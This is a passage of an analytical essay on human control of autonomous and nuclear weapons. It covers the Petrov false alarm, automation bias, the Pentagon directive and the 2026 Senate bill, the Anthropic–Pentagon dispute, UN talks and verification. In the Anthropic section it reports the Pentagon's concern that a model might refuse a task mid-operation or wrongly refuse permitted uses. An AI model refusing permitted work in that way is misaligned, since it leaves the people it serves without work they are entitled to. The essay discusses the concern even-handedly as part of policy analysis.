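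The details of the alarm matter too. Suppose only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms show that few. If false alarms happen once a century, the chance that a five-missile alarm is real would be only about 2%, even in the crisis. Petrov reasoned in roughly this way, without the numbers.

### Doubt in peacetime and in a crisis

In peacetime, an officer can safely assume without any special insight that a lone alarm is probably false. An officer who called every alarm false would have been right every time so far. He would be useless in a real attack, but nobody could tell him from an officer with good judgment by looking only at the record of false alarms.

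The same officer would find a false alarm much harder to dismiss in a crisis, when he has good reason to take it seriously and his leaders may be frightened. RAND notes that leaders may be more inclined to launch missiles in response to an apparent attack during a crisis or a conventional war. According to the nuclear command scholar Bruce Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and treated positive signs from any two as enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence might already be positive, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce that confidence.

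False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides move forces and hold exercises. If they became ten times as common, the share of alarms that were real in the example would fall from 91% back to 50%. Leaders who noticed only the higher risk of attack would be too confident that an alarm was real.

Even when 91% of alarms are real, firing in response to a false one would start the war that the warning system is meant to prevent. A leader can safely wait only if enough of the country's missiles would survive an attack. Otherwise, the pressure to fire is strong with or without a person in the loop.

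The autumn of 1983 was tense, but Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely. An officer who believed the Kremlin's warnings would have thought one much more likely, and might have reached a different conclusion from the same report of five missiles. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book, reports that Petrov thought most of his colleagues would have begun a war. He was the only officer at the station with a civilian education, and he said the others "were taught to give and obey orders". He may have underrated them, since Soviet crews generally distrusted their equipment. But if he was right, putting a person in the loop is not enough, because much depends on who that person is and how the army has trained them.

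### What the record leaves out

No false alarm has led to nuclear war, but if one had, there might be few people left to study it. The surviving record would therefore show people catching every dangerous alarm even if they were only fairly good at it. Scharre cites a 2014 Chatham House report on 13 nuclear near-incidents between 1962 and 2002. If each case had depended on one person making the right decision, and such people failed one time in five, there would still be a more than 5% chance that all 13 decided correctly. Thirteen successes therefore cannot rule out a failure rate far too high for nuclear weapons.

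This bias is smaller for less serious mistakes, because people survive to record them. One Soviet command centre out of about thirty obeyed a mistaken alert order. American crews started their bombers' engines in response to false data, though that was a precaution. In conventional war, where records survive even deadly mistakes, Patriot crews accepted false identifications and the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

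No country is known to have let a computer decide alone whether to launch nuclear missiles, so the false alarms cannot show that a carefully designed computer would have done worse than the people did.

People caused some of the alarms as well. In 1978 a Soviet commander ran training data to impress a visitor, and in 1979 somebody may have put American test data on live screens. More automation could have prevented these errors, for instance by disabling the training mode whenever the system was connected to higher command. It could not have prevented the alarms caused by the moon, the chip or the sunlight. Automation can block human errors in the data and still leave the decision to people, so these cases only slightly weaken the argument for keeping people in the loop.

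### Whether a better system would have fooled Petrov

Petrov doubted the alarm partly because Oko worked badly. According to a Chatham House study, his experience of patchy Soviet warning systems guided his intuition, and Podvig lists the systems' poor reliability among the factors that reduced the danger. A better system would have raised fewer false alarms, but its operators might have believed the few that remained.

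Psychologists who study automation call a similar trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The more work a machine does, the better people perform while it functions and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which supported the effect. More automation improved routine work and reduced people's workload, but it also made them less aware of what was happening and less able to cope when the machine failed. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

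The effect is less certain outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant and did not find that more automation made them worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues reply that the test was unsuitable because a valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped the operators kept working. They also point out that the operators reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased, but concede that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to complex real work.

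An officer may be right to put more trust in a better warning system. In the base-rate table, an alarm in a crisis is real 5% of the time if false alarms come twice a year, but 91% of the time if they come once a century. But the officer's trust may grow faster than the system's reliability. Suppose an old system raises ten false alarms a decade and its operators wrongly accept 1% of them, or 0.1 a decade. A new system raises only one a decade, but its operators would accept 20% of its false alarms, or 0.2 a decade, twice as many as before. The new system is safer only if its operators accept fewer than 10% of its false alarms.

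In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) fears that a modern officer would question the machine less than Petrov did, because people increasingly rely on algorithms in everyday life. She contrasts Petrov with the crews of the Patriot batteries and the Vincennes, who she thinks trusted their systems too much. The Patriot case supports her argument better, because the Vincennes's data were probably correct and the crew misread them.

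Training with deliberate false alarms might help, and so might a system that shows operators how it reached its conclusion. According to slides published by NASA, such transparency can reduce the harm from failures of automation while keeping its benefits. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that neural networks' decisions are hard to explain, which could make a false positive from one devastating. Petrov, who worked on Oko's software, could not find the cause of the alarm that night, but he knew enough about the system to distrust it.

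### Slow procedures

Podvig considers the Soviet policy of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching perhaps the most important protection against a false alarm. Under launch on warning, avoiding a mistaken launch depends on a few people reaching the right answer within minutes. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate the risk if both superpowers launched on warning. They found about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. That estimate depends on what they counted as severe, but it shows how much the launch policy matters.

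War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the option to fire American missiles before enemy warheads land makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. The article assumes that the United States would retaliate after a real attack anyway. This is persuasive as long as enough weapons and leaders would survive to retaliate. A country with a small force that an enemy could destroy on the ground might be unable to retaliate if it waited.

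This objection weakens the popular story about Petrov more than it weakens the case for human control, since people chose the Soviet policy of waiting and had to keep to it under pressure. But a government that wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war by mistake could probably do more by giving its leaders extra time than by looking for officers like Petrov. A person in the loop who has only three minutes to decide can do little to check a convincing false alarm.

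### AI that can weigh context

The argument from the false alarms developed around systems that could count missiles but could not assess whether an attack made sense. Scharre acknowledged in 2016 that future general AI might consider the broader context, though he thought it would bring potentially more serious risks. Today's language models can easily discuss whether a country would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. But asking one about September 1983 is a poor test, because its training texts almost certainly include Petrov's story and the right answer. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models often answered the same question about a new crisis differently when asked it again.

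Context can also make an attack seem more likely, so more information helps only if the system or person weighs it correctly. In the early 1980s about 300 Soviet operatives watched for 292 signs that the West was preparing for war. A primitive computer used their findings to estimate whether the Soviet Union should strike first. An AI that combined such reports with Oko's alarm might have rated an attack as more likely than Petrov did, especially if its Soviet designers had built their own fears into it.

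AI could still prevent some false alarms from becoming dangerous. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarises the argument that automation could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. An article in War on the Rocks adds that automated intelligence analysis could reassure leaders that nobody is attacking them. These benefits do not require a machine to make the final decision.

For example, a country could require both an officer and an AI to judge a warning to be real before it was passed up the chain of command. If each wrongly accepted 10% of false alarms, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would pass both. But if each also wrongly rejected 10% of real warnings, together they would stop 19% of them. A country that could retaliate after an attack could tolerate this, but one that had to launch on warning would find it much harder to tolerate. Their mistakes would not be independent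 if both relied on the same faulty satellite, or if the officer just followed the AI.

Scharre hoped that people and software would work best together, as they then did in chess. He conceded that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors, and he expected this to become true at longer time limits as computers improved. People could also stop adding anything to the judgment of missile warnings. If tests showed that an AI judged these warnings better than trained officers did, the argument that people understand context better would fail. Even then, nobody could test the system on a real nuclear attack, and whether a machine should make such a decision at all would remain a separate question.

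### How far the lesson applies to battlefield robots

| | Responding to a missile warning | A strike by a battlefield robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the attack is a mistake | possibly millions | usually a few, sometimes hundreds |
| Cost of wrongly holding back | lost missiles, perhaps the ability to retaliate | a missed target, or a ship lost to an incoming missile |
| Chance to correct a mistake | almost none after launch | none for the victims, but a commander can stop later strikes |
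| Time to decide | minutes, or longer if leaders plan to wait | seconds against a missile, hours or days for a planned strike |
| Number of decisions | a handful in decades | up to thousands a day |

The analogy between nuclear false alarms and conventional combat is weaker because the stakes in conventional combat are lower. A government can reasonably accept almost any delay to avoid a mistaken nuclear war, but a ship's crew cannot wait that long when a missile is about to hit. Armies also make so many decisions in battle that they can measure how often people and machines are wrong, which nobody can do for nuclear attacks. If software makes fewer mistakes than people in tests of a particular task, one famous success by a Soviet officer is a weak reason to prefer people for it.

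Base rates also differ. Suppose software correctly identifies 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a battlefield where 80% of vehicles are military, 99% of the vehicles it flags would be real targets. In a town where 1% are military, only 16% of the flagged vehicles would be real targets. Doubt like Petrov's is therefore most valuable where real targets are rare.

Even a small error rate is dangerous when a weapon system makes many decisions. Scharre reports that Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of those hit friendly aircraft. The army had deployed 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were potentially millions of encounters in which a battery could have made a mistake. If each of a million encounters had a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending in a mistaken attack, there would be about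 100 such attacks.

People did not prevent either shooting. In the first, the operator approved the attack. In the second, by Scharre's account, interference put a false missile on the screen. The operator switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. But after each shooting, the crew could stop its battery from firing again. Every copy of a faulty program may repeat the same mistake, so a person on the battlefield can still be useful after missing the first error, by stopping the ones that would follow. A human on the loop may be enough for this if the weapon fires slowly, but a nuclear launch leaves no chance to step in after the first mistake.

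Sometimes a person catches the first mistake. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia were using a bomb's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a church and no identifiable radar. The crew had live video, control of the weapon and no reason to fear for their own lives if they missed. A person watching sixty machines would have been much less likely to notice the steeple.

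An armed robot on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun, is the closest battlefield equivalent to Petrov's case. Real attacks are still rare then, so an apparent attack is quite likely to be a mistake, and one wrong shot could start a war. Scharre warns that sending an autonomous drone on such a patrol could mean delegating the decision to start hostilities. A commander who requires a person to approve the first shot might lose an uncrewed drone, a small loss compared with what Soviet leaders thought they might lose by waiting.

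## The rules states have set

No treaty yet specifically limits autonomous weapons other than mines, and American law does not require a person to approve each attack. Armed forces must still obey the general laws of war. Most other rules are either policies that governments set for their own militaries or political pledges that later leaders can drop.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, explained the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive binds the armed forces and the rest of the department, but not the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones.

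The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or request more input from an operator. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appeared in the 2012 version, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the revision did not add it.

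Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and the risk to anyone who is not a target. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research under secretary, and the three check the test results, the operators' training and the legal review. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

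Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | no | an operator selects the target |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | no | it fires at equipment, in defence of people |
| Supervised gun that defends a robot boat against drones | no | it fires at equipment, in defence of a deployed vehicle |
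| Device that disables vehicles without physical or lethal force | no | it can attack only equipment |
| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | yes | the defensive exemptions cover only equipment |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | yes, unless an earlier approval covers it | it attacks instead of defending |

Equipment often has people inside it, as did the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Even so, a new system built to do the Patriot's job could probably skip the senior review, though it would still have to pass ordinary testing and a legal review.

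The Pentagon classifies weapons by intended use, so a drone that could choose its own targets needs no senior review if the Pentagon intends operators always to choose them. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in any other way. This rule prohibits them from letting the drone choose targets without approval, but on some drones the switch might take only a change to a software setting.

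The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need", a provision that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticises. It is reasonable to have a way to act quickly in a war, but the directive sets no time limit on a waiver, and the pressure to field an untested weapon is greatest in the emergencies that would justify a waiver.

### The Senate's defence bill

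A defence secretary can have the directive rewritten, whereas only Congress can change a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for an annual defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill also explains "appropriate levels of human judgment" in more detail than the directive does. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, each system would have to:

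- allow human operators to supervise it and give them enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be valuable, because the Patriot and nuclear warning failures both showed how much people can learn from errors, including those that killed nobody.

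The bill's supervision requirement could restrict the Pentagon much more than the directive does. A drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna for receiving an operator's commands, would seem to violate that requirement. But the Pentagon might argue that a timer that ends the mission counts as a way to end an attack, and that supervision before launch is enough. On that reading, the bill would still allow a drone to search for targets after jamming has cut its link to the operator.

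The bill's effect would also depend on enforcement. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its bill is meant to govern their spread without slowing it.

The text is stricter on nuclear weapons, where it would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not prevent AI from analysing early-warning data, advising a president or choosing nuclear targets. A president who ordered a launch because of a model's mistaken warning would still comply with the bill, because the president would have made the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting eight days before the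 committee approved its bill, but the committee left the ban out.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its bill number. Senate Democrats had blocked it on 14 July because of the war with Iran (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)). The vote to take it up was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed (LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026)). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026)). The two chambers would have to agree on a single text, and they could change or drop the rules on autonomy in the process.

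### The push for speed

While Congress argued, the administration pressed the armed forces to adopt AI and robots faster. A presidential order of June 2026 aimed to speed up military AI, and on 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that an internal memo of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building cheap uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making losses more expensive for the enemy than for the United States.

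Neither the order nor the command abolishes the senior review. But officials under pressure to field weapons quickly may use the exemptions and the waiver more often. The department can also rewrite the directive if the review seems too slow, since no law yet prevents it.

The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the November memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The Pentagon could therefore begin building the command without the bill, but the requirements for records, supervision and an incident repository would have no legal force unless the bill became law.

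### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can limit how armed forces use their products through their terms of sale. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion. Those terms evidently allowed Claude's role in Maven.

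In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

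The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for instance if a model shut down unexpectedly during one. Its demand also implied that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

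Both positions have some merit. Soldiers cannot rely on software that may refuse a task during a battle, and a model trained to avoid one use might wrongly refuse a permitted one. But the armed forces can plan around a restriction they know about in advance, and sellers of other goods also set conditions. "Any lawful use" is also a broad term when no law specifically limits autonomous weapons. Anthropic's objection is about present reliability and would no longer apply if tests showed that the technology was safe enough, although the company would still decide that for its own product.

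Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing business with it. But the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

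On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November the court had not ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases.

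The case is about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons. Neither ruling settles whether the armed forces may use AI in such weapons. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would limit only the use of its own models, and the Pentagon could turn to a company with fewer conditions. If Anthropic ultimately loses, other companies might be discouraged from setting any conditions.

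### The UN talks

The 2025 drafts from the expert group at the UN talks in Geneva would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, for example because their effects are inherently indiscriminate. For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

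The bans would change less than they seem to, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The limits could matter more, but as with the American directive, each army would decide how much control a context requires. The ICRC's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would be much clearer, because it does not depend on a state's opinion of its own weapon.

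In November 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

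On 21 November, the members agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects the work to establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can only regulate. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and it sets no limits on weapons in the meantime.

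Russia did the most to weaken the outcome. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough.

The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. American governments have generally preferred voluntary standards, such as a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI under which signatories are expected to test their systems and train their operators. The declaration has no penalties for signatories that fail to do so.

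China's position is less favourable to a ban than it sounds. A 2018 Chinese position paper listed five features of fully autonomous lethal weapons, including no human involvement at any point in their operation, no way to stop them once started, and the ability to learn beyond what people expect. China has since used a similar description for the weapons it considers unacceptable. A loitering munition that somebody could switch off would not fit that description, so China could support a ban on the weapons it calls unacceptable and still build almost any autonomous weapon an army would want.

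States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as some observers and former military officials suggest. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus talks had failed to produce a ban. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, and many destroyed their stocks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left because they fear a Russian attack.

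A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face a harder test than the ban on mines did, because armies already had other ways to do most of what mines did, whereas jamming and shortages of soldiers make autonomy more attractive each year. A treaty without the main producers could still stop its members from buying such weapons and put some pressure on other states. But a consensus text that the main producers accepted might require very little of them.

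### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement does not define human control, set up a way to check it or legally bind either president's successors.

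In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 began with faulty information. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a country could let software alone judge whether an attack was under way, as long as a leader then gave the order. The 2022 pledge seems to require people to take part in that judgment too, as Petrov did when he doubted the satellite warning.

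Congress wrote a similar principle into the American defence act of December 2024, which states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy is already law, but it is weaker than the prohibition in the Senate's new bill.

Russia has not publicly made the same pledge, so other countries have fewer public commitments to hold it to. This does not show that Russia plans to automate a launch, since the Soviet leadership apparently rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter, its retaliation system.

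In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for such systems to remain under human control. More than a hundred countries voted for it. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported the principle of human control. The resolution is a recommendation, so no nuclear power has to follow it.

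None of these commitments gives leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. A promise not to launch on warning would, but neither the United States nor Russia has made one.

### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missiles and silos because these are large and hard to move, but a drone's autonomy may depend only on its software. Two drones that look identical may run different programs, or the same program with different settings, and a soldier can change the program or the settings shortly before a flight.

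Random inspections could in principle detect some cheating. Suppose a country secretly put forbidden software on 1% of its drones. Inspectors who examined 100 drones at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one with the software, and a 95% chance if they examined 300. But the country could load the software after the inspectors left. It would also have good reason to refuse the inspections, because an enemy who learned from the code how the drones recognise tanks could use that knowledge to disguise its own.

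The American review is hard for outsiders to check, even though it uses no secret technology. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the seven years since it began. Perhaps no weapon had needed it, or perhaps the Pentagon kept the reviews secret. When campaigners asked in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and deployments, so its members can now see more, but they can share only the unclassified information with outsiders.

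| Rule | What outsiders might find | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of American weapons | a list of approvals, if the Pentagon published one | how seriously the officials examined each weapon |
| A way for an operator to stop the weapon | wreckage with no receiver or cable | whether anyone was watching |
| A ban on targeting people | recovered software trained to recognise people | the target settings of a drone that exploded |
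| Limits on area and duration | the weapon's maximum range, and where it struck | the limits programmed for that flight |
| Human control of a nuclear launch | official statements and doctrine | how command computers and crews would act in a crisis |

Rules about a weapon's physical parts are the easiest to check. If a treaty required every weapon to carry a working receiver, investigators could look for one in the wreckage, as they looked for an antenna in Zaporizhzhia. Finding a receiver would not show that anyone had used it, and states would object that jamming makes receivers useless.

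In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the evidence that a person had authorised it. The army would give an international body only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. The code would not reveal the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. After a suspicious strike, inspectors could ask for the original record and check that it matched the code.

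This would stop an army from rewriting a record after it became embarrassing, but not from writing a false one at the start or leaving some strikes out. A drone operating without a communications link might also explode before sending its data home. The scheme would work best for governments that want to prove their innocence, though a government that refused to open a record would at least attract suspicion. The scheme could use the target records in the Senate's bill, although the bill is meant to help American officials, not foreign inspectors.

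Treaties without inspections have a mixed history. Countries have largely kept a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system, perhaps because such lasers offer little that other weapons do not. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. An unverified limit on battlefield autonomy risks similar cheating, because an army that broke it could keep its drones attacking through jamming while a rival that obeyed it could not.

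The nuclear pledge is the hardest to check because no nuclear power would let a rival inspect the computers and procedures that control its missiles. It may still be the easiest to keep, since a leader gains little by giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war without his approval, unless he fears, as Soviet leaders did, that an enemy will kill him before he can respond.
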